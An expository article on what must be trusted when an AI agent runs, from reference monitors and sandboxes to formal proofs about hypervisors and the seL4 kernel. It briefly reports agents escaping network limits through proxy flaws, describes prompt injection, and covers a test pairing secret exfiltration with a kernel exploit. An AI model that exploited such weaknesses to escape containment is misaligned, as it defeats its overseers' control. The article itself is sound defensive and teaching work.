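# Formal verification and open-source review of the trusted computing base for AI agents

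## What has to be trusted when an AI agent runs

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command, editing a file or calling a web service, and ordinary software carries them out. That software usually also limits the agent, for example by keeping it inside one directory, refusing certain requests or hiding passwords from it. These limits hold only if the parts that enforce them work correctly. Computer scientists call those parts the trusted computing base (TCB), meaning all hardware and software whose failure could break a stated security property, such as a guarantee that a certain file never leaves the machine. A component is "trusted" in this sense if the property depends on it, even if the component is badly written.

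Formal verification and review both give grounds for relying on a TCB. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a program meets its specification for all inputs and states the model covers. The specification is a precise statement of what the program may and must do. In a review, people and tools search the code for flaws, which someone then repairs, and outsiders can join in if the code is open source. Proof takes so much labour that the size of the TCB matters a great deal. *Formal System Verification for Trustworthy Embedded Systems* (Andronick, Klein and Murray, 2012) defines the TCB as the amount of code that needs verification for a given property to hold, and recommends shrinking it by isolating untrusted components from trusted ones. Under this definition, a single system can have a small TCB for one property and a much larger one for another.

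### The reference monitor

The idea of gathering a system's security into one small part goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a panel report for the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. The usual defence at the time was a barrier around the machine and its users, which does nothing against what the panel called a malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes and runs programs to take over the operating system. An agent with command-line access is in much the same position.

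The panel proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The list can be pictured as a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices across the top, and rights such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson set three requirements for the monitor: it must be tamperproof, it must run on every access, and it must be small enough for analysis and tests that can be assured to be complete.

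The second requirement has a consequence that is easy to miss: if the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs join the security apparatus and must meet the other two requirements themselves. Anderson applied this to a Honeywell computer of the day. Its hardware kept each user's program within its own memory, but the operating system handled input and output on users' behalf with that check switched off. The operating system therefore had to count as the monitor, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was already too large to analyse completely. Nor could attack tests fill the gap. When a hired team fails to break in, Anderson argued, the security of the system is simply unknown. (No team had failed so far.)

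### The agent as the adversary

A threat model states what an attacker can do and which parts of the system the attacker cannot compromise. Recent designs for agents treat the agent itself as untrusted. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026), a monitor for command-line agents, assumes that an adversary knows the full policy and can make the agent issue any command. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) treats the model, its tools, its memory and every process it starts as one untrusted unit inside a boundary.

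The model is assumed to be untrusted, whatever might cause it to misbehave. It may follow an instruction that somebody planted in a web page or a file, an attack known as indirect prompt injection, or it may pursue the wrong goal without any outside help. *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, calls the reason immaterial and grants the agent full privileges inside the sandbox. *Right to History* (2026), which describes a small kernel that records what agents do, bases the same assumption on the fact that models behave non-deterministically and nobody can formally verify them. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, describe the model's output as a proposal and not a command, and deterministic code accepts or rejects it.

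*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, defines the TCB differently. It also calls the model an untrusted code generator, but it includes the model's weights and standing instructions in the TCB. The two definitions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different properties. The model belongs in the TCB if the property is that the agent does what its user wants, since a model failure breaks that property. But other software can keep a certain file on the machine whatever the model outputs, so the model can stay outside the TCB for that purpose. Hempel and colleagues make this distinction explicitly. They guarantee confinement, meaning that nothing leaves unless the monitor releases it, even if the agent is fully hostile, but they don't guarantee authorization, meaning that the monitor releases only the right things.

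### One upload, part by part

An example from Sistla and colleagues shows how many parts of the system a single action involves. A company keeps its server inventory in a file. The user lets the agent read the inventory for local checks and upload harmless status reports to an outside site, but the inventory must not leave the company. The agent uploads a report, overwrites it with the inventory, and then runs the same upload command again. The second upload must fail because the report file now contains the inventory.

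The command first passes through the agent runtime, the program that sends text to the model and passes on the commands it returns. If the runtime executes a command directly, or submits one command for checking and executes another, later checks offer no protection. *Sandlock* (2026), which builds a sandbox from standard Linux features, accepts this risk and treats the runtime as trusted. Hempel and colleagues instead isolate the runtime together with the agent and check only what crosses the boundary.

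The policy engine decides whether written rules allow the action. In Sistla and colleagues' system, it keeps a sensitivity label on every file. Copying the inventory into the report also labels the report "sensitive", and a rule permits uploads of public files only, so the second upload fails. If the engine lost track of the label, or the rule had a gap, the inventory would get out in a request that looks properly authorised.

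The sandbox is the isolated environment in which the command runs. Here it gives the command a disposable layer over the file system, records its system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system) and keeps the changes only after approval. A flaw in the sandbox would let the command do things like read the developer's login keys or leave behind a script that runs later, unchecked.

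The kernel, the core of the operating system, lies underneath. It runs with full hardware privilege and performs every file and network operation. Some systems add a hypervisor, software that runs several virtual machines on one computer and keeps them apart. An agent that gains control of the host kernel can undo any sandbox, policy engine or proxy running on top of it. Several published designs assume this won't happen. Sistla and colleagues exclude kernel exploits from their scope, as does *Sandlock*. *BenchShield* (2026), which protects the scoring of agent tests from the agents under test, relies on the operating system and the container software to enforce the controls they report. The guarantees in all these works depend on the kernel, which is probably the largest program in the system.

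The network proxy receives the upload and forwards it if the destination is permitted. If the proxy fails, the agent can send anything anywhere, so the proxy is part of the trusted computing base. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI got past the limits on their network access. In its technical report, OpenAI traces this to previously unknown flaws in the package proxy that was supposed to give the agents controlled access to software.

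The upload also needs an access token, which a credential store holds. *SoK* rightly includes storing secrets and issuing credentials in the TCB, because an agent that obtains the token itself may be able to use it in requests that bypass the policy engine.

The last component that has to be trusted is the hardware. The processor keeps programs out of each other's memory and out of privileged mode, and every component above depends on that. Heiser (2026) notes in *seL4*, an article on the verified kernel of that name, that any operating system depends on the hardware beneath it to work correctly. Rapid, repeated access to one row of a memory chip can flip bits in a neighbouring row (the Rowhammer effect), and timing differences can leak data even when no software rule is broken.

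A full inventory of what must be trusted is longer. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents that extend themselves, lists the Python interpreter, the storage system and the human operator who approves requests. Sistla and colleagues add the compiler for the language they wrote their policy engine in. *Agent libOS* also cautions that a logged refusal is evidence only that the system stopped one checked action, not that the same effect was impossible by an unchecked path.

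### Containers, user-space kernels and small virtual machines

How much of this base an agent can attack depends on how the agent is isolated. In a container, the host's kernel gives a group of processes a restricted view of the machine. gVisor, from Google, puts a second kernel between the agent and the host. This second kernel runs in user space, as a program without hardware privilege. Firecracker, from Amazon Web Services, runs the agent in a small virtual machine with its own full kernel.

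| Form | What answers the agent's system calls | What one has to trust | Effect of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host kernel, directly | The host kernel and the container software | One kernel flaw can expose the host and every other container |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | The second kernel | The second kernel, and the host kernel behind the fewer calls that reach it | A flaw in the second kernel leaves the attacker facing the host kernel and the restrictions around it |
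| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | The guest kernel, which needs no trust | The virtual machine monitor, the host kernel with its hypervisor code, and the processor's virtualization features | A flaw in the guest kernel stays inside; a flaw in the monitor or hypervisor can expose the host |

All three normally run on a Linux host. Heiser puts mainstream operating systems at tens of millions of lines of code, so the three differ little in total code size. gVisor and Firecracker add code of their own, but they reduce how much of the host kernel an agent can reach. Reducing the privileged code itself requires replacing the host kernel with a microkernel, which contains only the few functions that must run with full privilege. Heiser gives 10,000 to 12,000 lines for the microkernel seL4, which a later section covers.

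In July 2026, the software company Red Hat published a test of the same coding agent in three set-ups: a small virtual machine alone, a container with a filtering network proxy alone, and the two together. One attack sent secrets to an outside server. The other used a real flaw in the Linux kernel, exploitable with a 732-byte script, to corrupt file data shared by containers on the same host. The virtual machine stopped only the kernel attack, the proxy stopped only the leak of secrets, and the combination stopped both. Without the virtual machine, the kernel attack compromised the host. Red Hat sells one of the two products and chose one attack suited to each layer, so the test does not measure how often either layer fails. It does confirm that isolation without a check on outgoing traffic leaves permitted channels open to misuse.

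Agents can run in small virtual machines with a monitor outside without much delay. Hempel and colleagues tested this setup and measured delays of about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per network request, which is little compared with the time a model takes to answer.

### Expected flaws by size

Heiser cites a rule of thumb from software engineering of 1 to 3 bugs per 1,000 lines. For an ordinary kernel of 10,000 lines, without a proof, this gives

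10,000 × (1 to 3) / 1,000 = 10 to 30 bugs,

and for a kernel of 20 million lines

20,000,000 × (1 to 3) / 1,000 = 20,000 to 60,000 bugs.

These figures are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. The rule is about twenty years old, and Heiser, allowing for better code since then, claims only that mainstream systems contain thousands of faults. Bugs also cluster in some kinds of code, especially device drivers, and a given machine loads only a fraction of the drivers in the Linux source. Most bugs are not security holes. Heiser counts about 10 critical exploits a year for Linux in the public list of vulnerabilities, far fewer than the tens of thousands of bugs in the estimate, though the list includes only vulnerabilities that someone has found.

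The comparison between the two kernels is more reliable than either figure. If their flaw densities are similar, the large kernel has about 2,000 times as many flaws, and more careful programming could not plausibly make up that difference. The operating system that Anderson rejected in 1972 as too big to analyse was less than a fiftieth the size of the large kernel, even counting each machine instruction as a full line.

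### High assurance and its grades

High assurance means confidence in a security property based on strong evidence, such as machine-checked proof, rather than on testing alone. The US Department of Defense tried to grade assurance in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, which sorts systems into four divisions from D up to A. The highest class, A1, requires a formal model of the security policy, a formal top-level specification of the TCB, and a combination of formal and informal arguments that the specification is consistent with the model.

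The link from the specification to the running program is looser. Developers may map the specification to the source code by hand, and a system can earn an A1 rating even if testers find a few correctable flaws in its implementation. The Department of Defense's Orange Book mentions formal verification of source code only under "Beyond Class (A1)", among improvements that were mostly beyond the technology of the time. The Common Criteria, the international standard that succeeded the Orange Book, grade evaluations from EAL1 to EAL7. The top level is titled "formally verified design and tested", and its formal requirements also cover the design. A product can therefore hold the highest grade in either scheme without a proof about its code.

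### Which parts can have a proof

Code-level proof is realistic today for small components with a clear task, such as microkernels and policy engines. A policy engine is suitable because it computes a decision from a request and a set of rules and seldom touches hardware. The part of a hypervisor that isolates virtual machines is also suitable if its designers separate it from the rest. Heiser expects more verified components to follow on top of seL4, where the kernel isolates modules so that each can be verified separately. Most modules in the system he describes have fewer than 500 lines, and early trials suggest that automated tools can handle such code. Size limits what can be verified because, by his account, verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size.

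A trusted component may be small enough to verify formally and still lack a proof. *Right to History* assumes that its kernel is correct and leaves machine-checked verification to future work. Sistla and colleagues can prove properties of their policies, but they have no proof that their software correctly infers from system calls what a command did. They tested this earlier step by fuzzing, which means running it on many generated inputs.

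The rest of the base depends on review. That includes the Linux kernel on the host, the container software, the Python interpreter, the package servers, most credential stores and the proxies that parse whatever an agent sends. Hardware is harder to verify or review. Formal descriptions of the Arm and RISC-V instruction sets exist, and the seL4 proofs connect to them, but as Heiser concedes, nothing guarantees that a given processor behaves as described.

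## How code is proved to meet a specification

A hypervisor isolates an agent's virtual machine from others on the same computer mainly by controlling memory. It divides the computer's physical memory into pages, usually 4 kilobytes each, and keeps a page table for each virtual machine that lists the pages it can use. The processor checks this table whenever the virtual machine reads or writes memory. If the same page appears in the tables of two virtual machines, each can read and overwrite what the other stores there.

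The function that gives a page to a virtual machine is a good worked example because it is short and isolation depends on it. The version below simplifies the bookkeeping that *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes for a modified form of KVM, the hypervisor inside Linux. For each page p, owner[p] is the machine that owns the page, or FREE. For each machine m, table[m] is the set of pages in its page table.

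```
give(p, m):
    if owner[p] ≠ FREE: return REFUSED
    owner[p] := m
    add p to table[m]
    return OK
```

### The invariant and the contract

An invariant is a statement that is true when the system starts and stays true after every step it can take. The one wanted here is that no page belongs to two machines. It is tempting to state this about the owner record alone, but that would be worthless. The record has one slot per page, so it can never show two owners, whatever the code does. The processor ignores the record and uses the tables, so the invariant has to tie the two together:

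I: for every page q and every machine n, if q is in table[n], then owner[q] = n.

If a page were in the tables of both A and B, then by I its owner would be both A and B, which is impossible. Li and colleagues prove the same invariant for their hypervisor.

A function's contract consists of a precondition, which must be true when the function starts, and a postcondition, which the function guarantees when it ends. The precondition of give is that I holds, p is an existing page and m is an existing machine. The postcondition is that I still holds and one of two outcomes has occurred. If owner[p] was FREE, the result is OK, owner[p] is now m, p is in table[m], and nothing else has changed. Otherwise, the result is REFUSED and nothing has changed.

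Without the words "nothing else has changed", a function that gave page p to B and also emptied A's table would meet the contract. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* describes a real contract of this kind for the Nitro Isolation Engine, which separates virtual machines in Amazon's cloud. When the engine receives a request to switch on a virtual processor that is already running, it must return a particular error code and leave the rest of the system state unchanged.

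Logicians write a contract as {P} C {Q}, which means that if P holds and program C runs, Q holds afterwards. Partial correctness requires Q to hold only if C finishes, while total correctness also requires C to finish. Amazon proves total correctness for its engine, using a definition that also rules out crashes and memory errors.

### A test that passes and a proof that fails

Suppose a programmer leaves out the ownership check:

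```
give_unchecked(p, m):
    owner[p] := m
    add p to table[m]
    return OK
```

A plausible test starts with four free pages, gives page 0 to machine A and page 1 to machine B, and confirms that each machine has its page and that the tables don't overlap. The unchecked version passes this test. It would also pass a much longer test whose requests came from an ordinary memory allocator, because a working allocator selects only free pages. The fault appears only when someone requests a page that is already taken, as an attacker who controls the host might do.

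A proof has to cover that request too. It starts from any state in which I holds, with any p and m, and must show that I holds after the call. Since I is a claim about every page q and every machine n, there are three cases:

1. q is a different page from p. The function touches neither owner[q] nor q's place in any table, so the claim holds as before.
2. q is p, and n is m. The owner of p is now m, as I requires.
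3. q is p, and n is some other machine. The owner of p is now m, so the claim holds only if p is not in table[n].

In the checked version, the third case can be proved. The check established that owner[p] was FREE, but if p had been in table[n], its owner would have been n. In the unchecked version, nothing is known about the earlier value of owner[p], so the goal "p is not in table[n]" cannot be proved. The unproved goal also identifies the bug, since with p = 0, n = A and m = B, page 0 ends up in both tables.

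Li and colleagues found a fault of this kind in an earlier version of their own hypervisor. The host could propose a 2-megabyte page, which consists of 512 ordinary pages, but the code checked the owner of only the first one. A test would have exposed this only if one of the other 511 already belonged to a virtual machine.

Tests remain useful even where a proof exists. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi calls tests and proofs complementary, since tests also cover the parts of the system that nobody has verified yet.

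### Working backwards from the postcondition

In the proof above, a person chose the cases. A weakest-precondition calculus makes most of this mechanical. It starts from the postcondition Q and moves backwards through the program, working out at each statement the least that must be true beforehand. The main rules are short:

wp(x := e, Q) = Q with e in place of x

wp(S; T, Q) = wp(S, wp(T, Q))

wp(if c then S else T, Q) = (if c, then wp(S, Q)) and (if not c, then wp(T, Q))

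For an addition x + y, to take Amazon Science's example, the weakest precondition is that the sum does not overflow. For give_unchecked with I as the postcondition, the rules produce this condition:

W: I holds for every page other than p, and p is in no table except perhaps table[m].

The remaining step is to show that the contract's precondition implies W. I implies only the first half of W, so the proof fails for the same reason as before. For the checked version, the calculation gives "if owner[p] = FREE, then W; otherwise I", and I implies this whole condition.

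Software can apply such rules automatically. In their lecture notes, Sewell, Tanaka and Sison present a command that does this using a huge collection of stored rules. The command came out of the proofs of the seL4 microkernel. Loops are the main exception, because the calculus cannot step backwards through an unknown number of repetitions. Someone has to supply an invariant, a condition that holds on every pass.

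### One piece of memory at a time

Real code keeps its records in memory and reaches them through pointers. If two pointers happen to lead to overlapping addresses, a write to table[m] could also change the owner of some unrelated page. An ordinary proof would have to exclude such overlaps between every pair of objects. Separation logic, which researchers developed for programs with pointers, builds the exclusion into its notation. The formula P ∗ Q means that memory splits into two parts with no address in common, where P is true of one part and Q of the other. The formula x ↦ v describes a part that consists of the location x with the value v in it. For a free page, the contract of give becomes:

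{owner[p] ↦ FREE ∗ table[m] ↦ T} give(p, m) {owner[p] ↦ m ∗ table[m] ↦ T ∪ {p}}

This contract mentions only two pieces of memory, and a program that satisfies it can touch no others. The frame rule then extends the result to the whole machine:

from {P} C {Q}, conclude {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}.

Here R can describe everything else, such as A's table and the contents of every page. The frame rule establishes that nothing else has changed, so the contract doesn't need a clause for it.

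The logic can also express ownership. Let page(p) stand for the right to use page p. The formula page(p) ∗ page(p) is always false, since memory cannot split into two separate parts that both contain p. If ∗ joins the descriptions of A's pages and B's pages, no page can belong to both. A proof of give transfers page(p) from the free pool to m, but in a proof of give_unchecked there is no page(p) to transfer.

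The programming language Rust uses a related idea. Its compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value and rejects code that uses a value after giving it away. *Verus* (2023) describes a tool that applies these rules to "ghost" permissions, which exist only during checking and add nothing to the compiled code. With such a tool, a programmer could make a call to `give` use up the caller's permission for page `p`. A second call for the same page would then need a permission that the caller no longer has.

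### From the specification to the code

So far, a page table has been a simple set. In a real hypervisor it is a tree of arrays, and several processors read it at once. Refinement connects the simple description to the complicated code. The specification is itself a small abstract machine, whose state records who owns each page and in which give is one indivisible step. A relation R links each state of the real memory to the abstract state that it represents. The proof must show that the two start out linked and that they stay linked:

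if R(c, a) holds and the code goes from c to c′, then the specification allows a to go to some a′ for which R(c′, a′) holds.

The abstract machine may also stand still while the code does internal work. Applying the condition step after step shows that each behaviour of the code is a behaviour of the specification:

behaviours(code) ⊆ behaviours(specification).

Anything true of all behaviours of the specification is therefore true of the code, so the proof of I need only cover the small machine. The seL4 project says that its C code behaves precisely as specified "and nothing more". The code may, however, do less than the specification allows. If the specification permitted a refusal at any time, a function that refused every request would refine it.

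Refinement can be proved one layer at a time. Li and colleagues split the trusted core of their hypervisor into 34 layers. After proving that one layer's code refines its specification, they could use the specification in place of that code when proving the next layer. For the page tables, they first showed that the page-table tree is equivalent to a plain array, and they treated each large page as 512 small ones.

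Refinement protects secrets only if the definition of "behaviour" includes everything an attacker can observe. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a faulty function that writes the wrong page number into a table, immediately overwrites it with the right one, and holds a lock throughout. Its end result is correct, and by their account earlier refinement methods would accept it. But the processor's memory hardware ignores software locks, so while the wrong number is in the table, the virtual machine using that table can read another machine's page from a second processor. Their method therefore requires the code to expose only those intermediate states that the specification also exposes. The faulty function fails this proof because, besides the states of the table before and after the change, it exposes a third state containing the wrong number.

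### Confidentiality and integrity

Even a perfect proof of I does not rule out data leaking from one machine to another. Suppose page 7 holds a password that belongs to machine A. When A shuts down, the hypervisor removes the page from A's table, marks it FREE, and later gives it to B without erasing it. I holds at every step, yet B can read the password, because I does not cover the contents of pages.

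Noninterference fills this gap. Let V(σ, o) be the part of the system state σ that an observer o can see. For a virtual machine, that means its processor registers and the contents of the pages in its table. Two states look the same to o if V gives the same result for both. Confidentiality is then a statement about pairs of states:

if V(σ₁, o) = V(σ₂, o), and the same operation takes σ₁ to σ₁′ and σ₂ to σ₂′, then V(σ₁′, o) = V(σ₂′, o).

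To apply it, we can compare two states that differ only in the password left on page 7. The page is free, so both states look the same to B. After give(7, B), B sees a different password in each case, and the proof fails. The remedy is to erase pages, and the hypervisor of Li and colleagues does this by filling a page with zeros when a machine gives it up. Adding the invariant that every free page contains only zeros rules out the two states in the example, so the proof for give succeeds.

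A program can leak information about a secret without copying it. In Amazon Science's example, a program tests a private register and, depending on the result, writes 1 into a public one. Someone who sees only the public register can then infer something about the private one. This violates the formula because two states that looked the same to that observer before the program ran can look different afterward.

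Useful systems also disclose some things on purpose. A virtual machine that sends a network packet through the host has to show the host that packet. One way to allow this is to let D(σ) stand for the data that the policy permits the operation to disclose to o, and to add a condition:

if V(σ₁, o) = V(σ₂, o) and D(σ₁) = D(σ₂), and the same operation takes σ₁ to σ₁′ and σ₂ to σ₂′, then V(σ₁′, o) = V(σ₂′, o).

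Li and colleagues achieve a similar effect by replacing each disclosed value in their specification with a stand-in that depends only on the state of the party reading it, so that a permitted disclosure never counts as a difference. They allow virtual machines three kinds of disclosure: pages that a machine explicitly shares, register values that the host needs to imitate a device, and requests to switch virtual processors on or off. Anyone relying on such a theorem has to examine its list of permitted disclosures closely, because a theorem that permits too many can be true and still protect very little.

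Integrity concerns changes instead of observations. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, defines it for Amazon's engine as the property that operations on one virtual machine leave the private state of every other machine unaffected:

if an operation on machine n takes σ to σ′, and m is a different machine, then V(σ′, m) = V(σ, m).

After give_unchecked has put page 0 into both tables, B's first write to that page changes what A sees, so integrity fails. The integrity formula also covers a case that the confidentiality formula does not. The confidentiality formula compares the same operation in both states, but machine A might choose a different operation depending on its secret. If the integrity formula holds, neither choice changes B's view.

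Li and colleagues report that they found most of the bugs while doing the noninterference proofs. Proving that code refines its specification does not make the code secure if the specification is insecure. One of these bugs was a variant of the missing check. The code checked who owned a page, but a second processor could make the same check just before the first recorded the new owner, and then map the page for the host. Li and colleagues fixed this by holding the lock until the page-table update was complete.

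### Four families of tools

Verification tools differ mostly in how much of the proof a person must supply. An SMT solver, such as Z3, automatically decides whether a logical formula over numbers, strings or other data can be satisfied. A verifier built on an SMT solver computes weakest preconditions, then uses the solver to search for a state that meets the contract's precondition but violates the computed one. If no such state exists, the contract holds. A proof assistant is a program in which people or tools write proofs that a small core checks.

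| Family | Input | Output | Human labour | What one has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive proof (Isabelle/HOL, Lean, Rocq) | A logical model of the code, a specification and a proof | A theorem about all inputs and sizes in the model | Highest: specifications, invariants and many of the proof steps | The checking core, and the match between the model and the code |
| Solver-backed program verifiers (Verus, Dafny) | Source code with contracts and loop invariants | A verdict for all inputs, or the condition that could not be shown | Medium: annotations, and hints where the solver gets stuck | The translation into formulas, and the solver |
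| Bounded model checking (Kani) | Source code and a short test program with open inputs | A failing input, or no failure within the bound | Lowest: a test program and a bound | The translation, the solver, and any hand-written substitutes for real functions |
| Model checking of designs (TLA+) | A mathematical description of a design, at a chosen size | A sequence of steps that leads to a violation, or none at that size | Low to medium: the description and the properties | The checker, and the match between the design and the code, which it does not examine |

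In every family, one also has to trust that the specification captures what people want. Most code-level results depend on the compiler too.

Amazon's *Isabelle/HOL*, an article on the proof assistant behind the Nitro proofs, attributes differences in labour to the language people use to state their claims. Powerful automatic solvers exist for logic with only "and", "or" and "not", and also for first-order logic, which adds "for all" and "there exists". Higher-order logic can also make statements about all sets or all functions, but it has no full automation, so proofs take considerable labour. Li and colleagues needed two person-years and about 32,700 lines of specification and proof in Coq, since renamed Rocq, for a core of 3,800 lines of code, or almost nine lines per line of code.

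One project can combine several families. According to Mulligan, Amazon proved the main properties of its engine in Isabelle/HOL, and it used Verus and Iris, a separation logic, for the locks that coordinate processors. Amazon also used Kani as one of its routine engineering checks. Design checkers suit faults like the race described above. A TLA+ model with two processors and a single page is large enough to reveal the race, because the checker tries every order in which the steps can occur.

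### Why a bounded check can miss a fault

Two machines and four pages give 3⁴ = 81 possible owner records, since each page belongs to A, to B or to nobody. Each of the two tables can be any of 2⁴ = 16 sets of pages, so the system has

81 × 16 × 16 = 20,736 states.

A computer can check `give` in all of them almost instantly. But a server with 16 gigabytes of memory has 4,194,304 pages, so there are 3 to the power of 4,194,304 possible owner records, a number with about two million digits.

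Solvers reason about formulas, so they don't need to visit all those states one by one. The more serious problem is that verifying the code for one number of pages doesn't show that it is correct for a larger number. Suppose the code checks the owner of page p correctly but keeps only the lowest 8 bits of p when it writes to the table. With up to 256 pages, numbered from 0 to 255, this code is correct in every state, and there are already about 10¹²² possible owner records. If someone adds page 256, its lowest 8 bits are all zero, so the code maps page 0, which may belong to another machine. The three-case proof given earlier avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the number of pages.

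A bounded check is a proof if the bound covers everything the program can do. Kani, a checker for Rust, copies the body of a loop up to the chosen number of times and then tests whether the loop could continue. If it could, Kani reports that the result is inconclusive. In *Kani*, Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026) apply this method to a function from Firecracker that computes the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers. The function's loop runs at most 93 times, so a bound of 94 is enough, but the check had not finished after an hour.

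They then gave Kani a loop invariant, which states that the current pair of numbers always has the same common divisors as the original pair. This lets Kani use induction, checking that the invariant holds at the start and that one arbitrary pass through the loop preserves it. The check took 0.54 seconds. But the solver could not prove from the invariant that the result divides both inputs, so they settled for the much weaker postcondition that the result is positive.

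Incomplete checks can still find faults that tests miss. Delmas and colleagues describe a function in Amazon's network software that calculates how much data fits into a packet. A fuzzing tool ran it 16,777,216 times without a failure, but Kani found a failing case in 20 seconds, near the point where a length field grows from one byte to two.

They also warn about assumptions that can never be true. If the harness for `give` assumed that page p is both free and owned by A, no state would satisfy the assumption, and the check would pass without testing any states.

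### The small checking core

With a proof assistant, it doesn't matter whether the author of a proof is careless, dishonest or a language model. Amazon's article on Isabelle/HOL explains that only a limited part of the program, the core, can create a theorem. In Isabelle, a theorem is a special kind of data that the core produces by applying basic rules of logic. One such rule takes the theorems "A" and "if A, then B" and returns the theorem "B". All other parts of the system, including search procedures and links to outside solvers, must use these rules to create theorems. A bug in a search procedure can waste time or miss a proof, but it can't produce a false theorem unless the core has a bug too. In Lean and Rocq, the surrounding tools instead build a complete proof as a data object, which the core then checks.

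Suppose someone submits a proof that give_unchecked preserves I. In the third case, the proof needs the statement "p is not in table[n]". That statement does not follow from the premises, so no sequence of correct rule applications leads to it. The core therefore rejects the proof, however convincing the accompanying explanation is.

A complicated tool is easier to trust if it produces a proof that its output is correct. Trustworthy Systems' *AutoCorres* describes a program that translates C code into a form that is easier to reason about and generates an Isabelle proof that each translation is correct, so users don't have to trust the translator. A solver-backed verifier usually produces no such proof, so its users have to trust both the solver and the translation.

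Checking a finished proof takes far less effort than writing it. Amazon says an ordinary laptop can check the company's quarter-million-line proof in half an hour, so anyone with the files can repeat the check.

People still have to read the theorem and the definitions it uses. The core would accept a proof that each page has at most one entry in the owner record, which is true even of give_unchecked. Readers also have to look for gaps and added assumptions. Isabelle and Lean both let an author skip a step by writing "sorry", which is convenient while a proof is being written. Lean can list every assumption behind a finished theorem, including any skipped step.

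## The seL4 microkernel and its proofs

On 29 July 2009, the Trustworthy Systems group in Sydney completed a proof about seL4, an operating-system kernel it had written. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, this made seL4 the first kernel with a machine-checked proof about its code. The code and the proofs have been open source since 2014. Most sandbox designs for agents assume that the underlying kernel has no exploitable flaw, and seL4's proofs establish a large part of that assumption for seL4.

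### What the kernel does and leaves out

The designers of seL4 keep a function out of the kernel if it can work in an ordinary process. According to Heiser, the kernel provides only threads, address spaces that closely follow the processor's page tables, a way for one process to call another, a simple signal for synchronisation, limits on processor time, and the handling of interrupts and hardware faults. File systems, network protocols and device drivers run outside the kernel as processes without hardware privilege, so a faulty file system can lose files but cannot write to the kernel's memory.

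Most memory allocation happens outside the seL4 kernel. At start-up, the kernel reserves a fixed amount of memory for itself and passes the rest to the first process. After that, any process that creates a thread must supply the memory for the kernel's record of that thread. The kernel therefore cannot run out of memory, and a process that creates thousands of threads uses up only its own share.

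### Capabilities

A capability is an unforgeable token for specific rights over one object, such as the right to read one page of memory or to send on one channel. The kernel keeps all capabilities in its own memory and processes refer to them by number, so a process cannot create one by writing to memory it can access. Any request to act on an object must name a capability that permits the action. A process's capabilities correspond to its row in Anderson's table of programs and files.

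Linux and other mainstream systems instead attach a list of permitted users to each file, and a program normally runs with all the rights of its user. This leads to a problem called the confused deputy. Suppose a logging service appends text to any file that a client names, and has permission to write to the agent's policy file, which the agent cannot write to directly. The agent can still add a rule to its policy by asking the service to log the rule to that file. The operating system allows the write because the service has the right to make it. On seL4, the agent would have to send a capability for the file with its request, and it has none for the policy file. Heiser says that seL4 is not prone to such attacks, but that depends partly on how developers write the services. A service that accepted a file name and opened the file with its own capability would have the same problem.

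A process can derive an equal or weaker capability from one it holds, give the derived capability to another process, and revoke it later. A manager process that set up an agent's part of the system can therefore remove the agent completely by revoking everything it delegated.

### An agent in a Linux virtual machine

Most agents need Linux, which seL4 can run in a virtual machine. A virtual machine monitor, an ordinary process outside the kernel, imitates the devices that Linux expects to find. Each virtual machine has its own monitor. The company in the earlier upload example could build its system from these parts:

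| Part | Capabilities it holds | Do the agent's limits depend on it? | Do the kernel proofs cover its code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux virtual machine with the agent | Its own memory | No | No |
| Virtual machine monitor | That memory, the virtual processor, and a channel to the policy component | No | No |
| Policy component | Channels to the monitor and the network driver, and the memory with the access token | Yes | No |
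| Network driver | The network card, and a channel to the policy component | Yes | No |
| seL4 | (It enforces the capabilities of the others) | Yes | Yes, for most of its C code in a verified configuration |

When the agent uploads a report, Linux sends the data to an imitated network card. The monitor passes the data to the policy component, which checks it and forwards it to the driver. Even if the agent took over the Linux kernel, as in Red Hat's test, and then the monitor, it would still have only the one channel. The proofs establish that the kernel offers no way to bypass the policy component or tamper with it, which meets two of Anderson's three requirements. They do not establish that the policy component makes the right decisions, so every theorem about seL4 would remain true even if the component approved the upload of the inventory.

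The network driver is in the trusted computing base because a network card can write to memory without going through the page tables. A malicious driver could use the card to overwrite the kernel. Trustworthy Systems says the seL4 proofs assume that such devices are absent or do not misbehave, so their drivers need proofs of their own. Many computers have an IOMMU, a unit that restricts which memory a device can reach, but no verified configuration of seL4 takes it into account.

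The theorems also hold only if the system starts in a suitable configuration. Integrity requires that isolated components have no write access to each other's memory. The seL4 project specifies that confidentiality holds between the security domains of the kernel's domain scheduler, not between arbitrary threads, so the designer has to put the agent and the secrets in separate domains. Developers can describe the intended capabilities in a small language called capDL, and an initialiser program sets them up at boot. For one configuration, a proof shows that the result matches the description.

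### From security properties to machine code

The security properties at the top of the proof chain are integrity and confidentiality, which the previous section defined, and availability, which means that an application cannot interfere with other applications' access to resources. On seL4, an application's capabilities determine which data it may change or learn. (The confidentiality theorem does not cover leaks through timing.) Researchers proved these properties for the abstract specification, which describes in Isabelle/HOL what each system call does. A second proof shows that the C code refines the specification, and a third links the compiled binary to the C code:

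behaviours(binary) ⊆ behaviours(C code) ⊆ behaviours(specification).

The security properties therefore carry over to the code. The refinement proof, the middle link, also rules out whole classes of common bugs, such as buffer overflows and crashes inside the kernel, because the specification contains no such behaviour.

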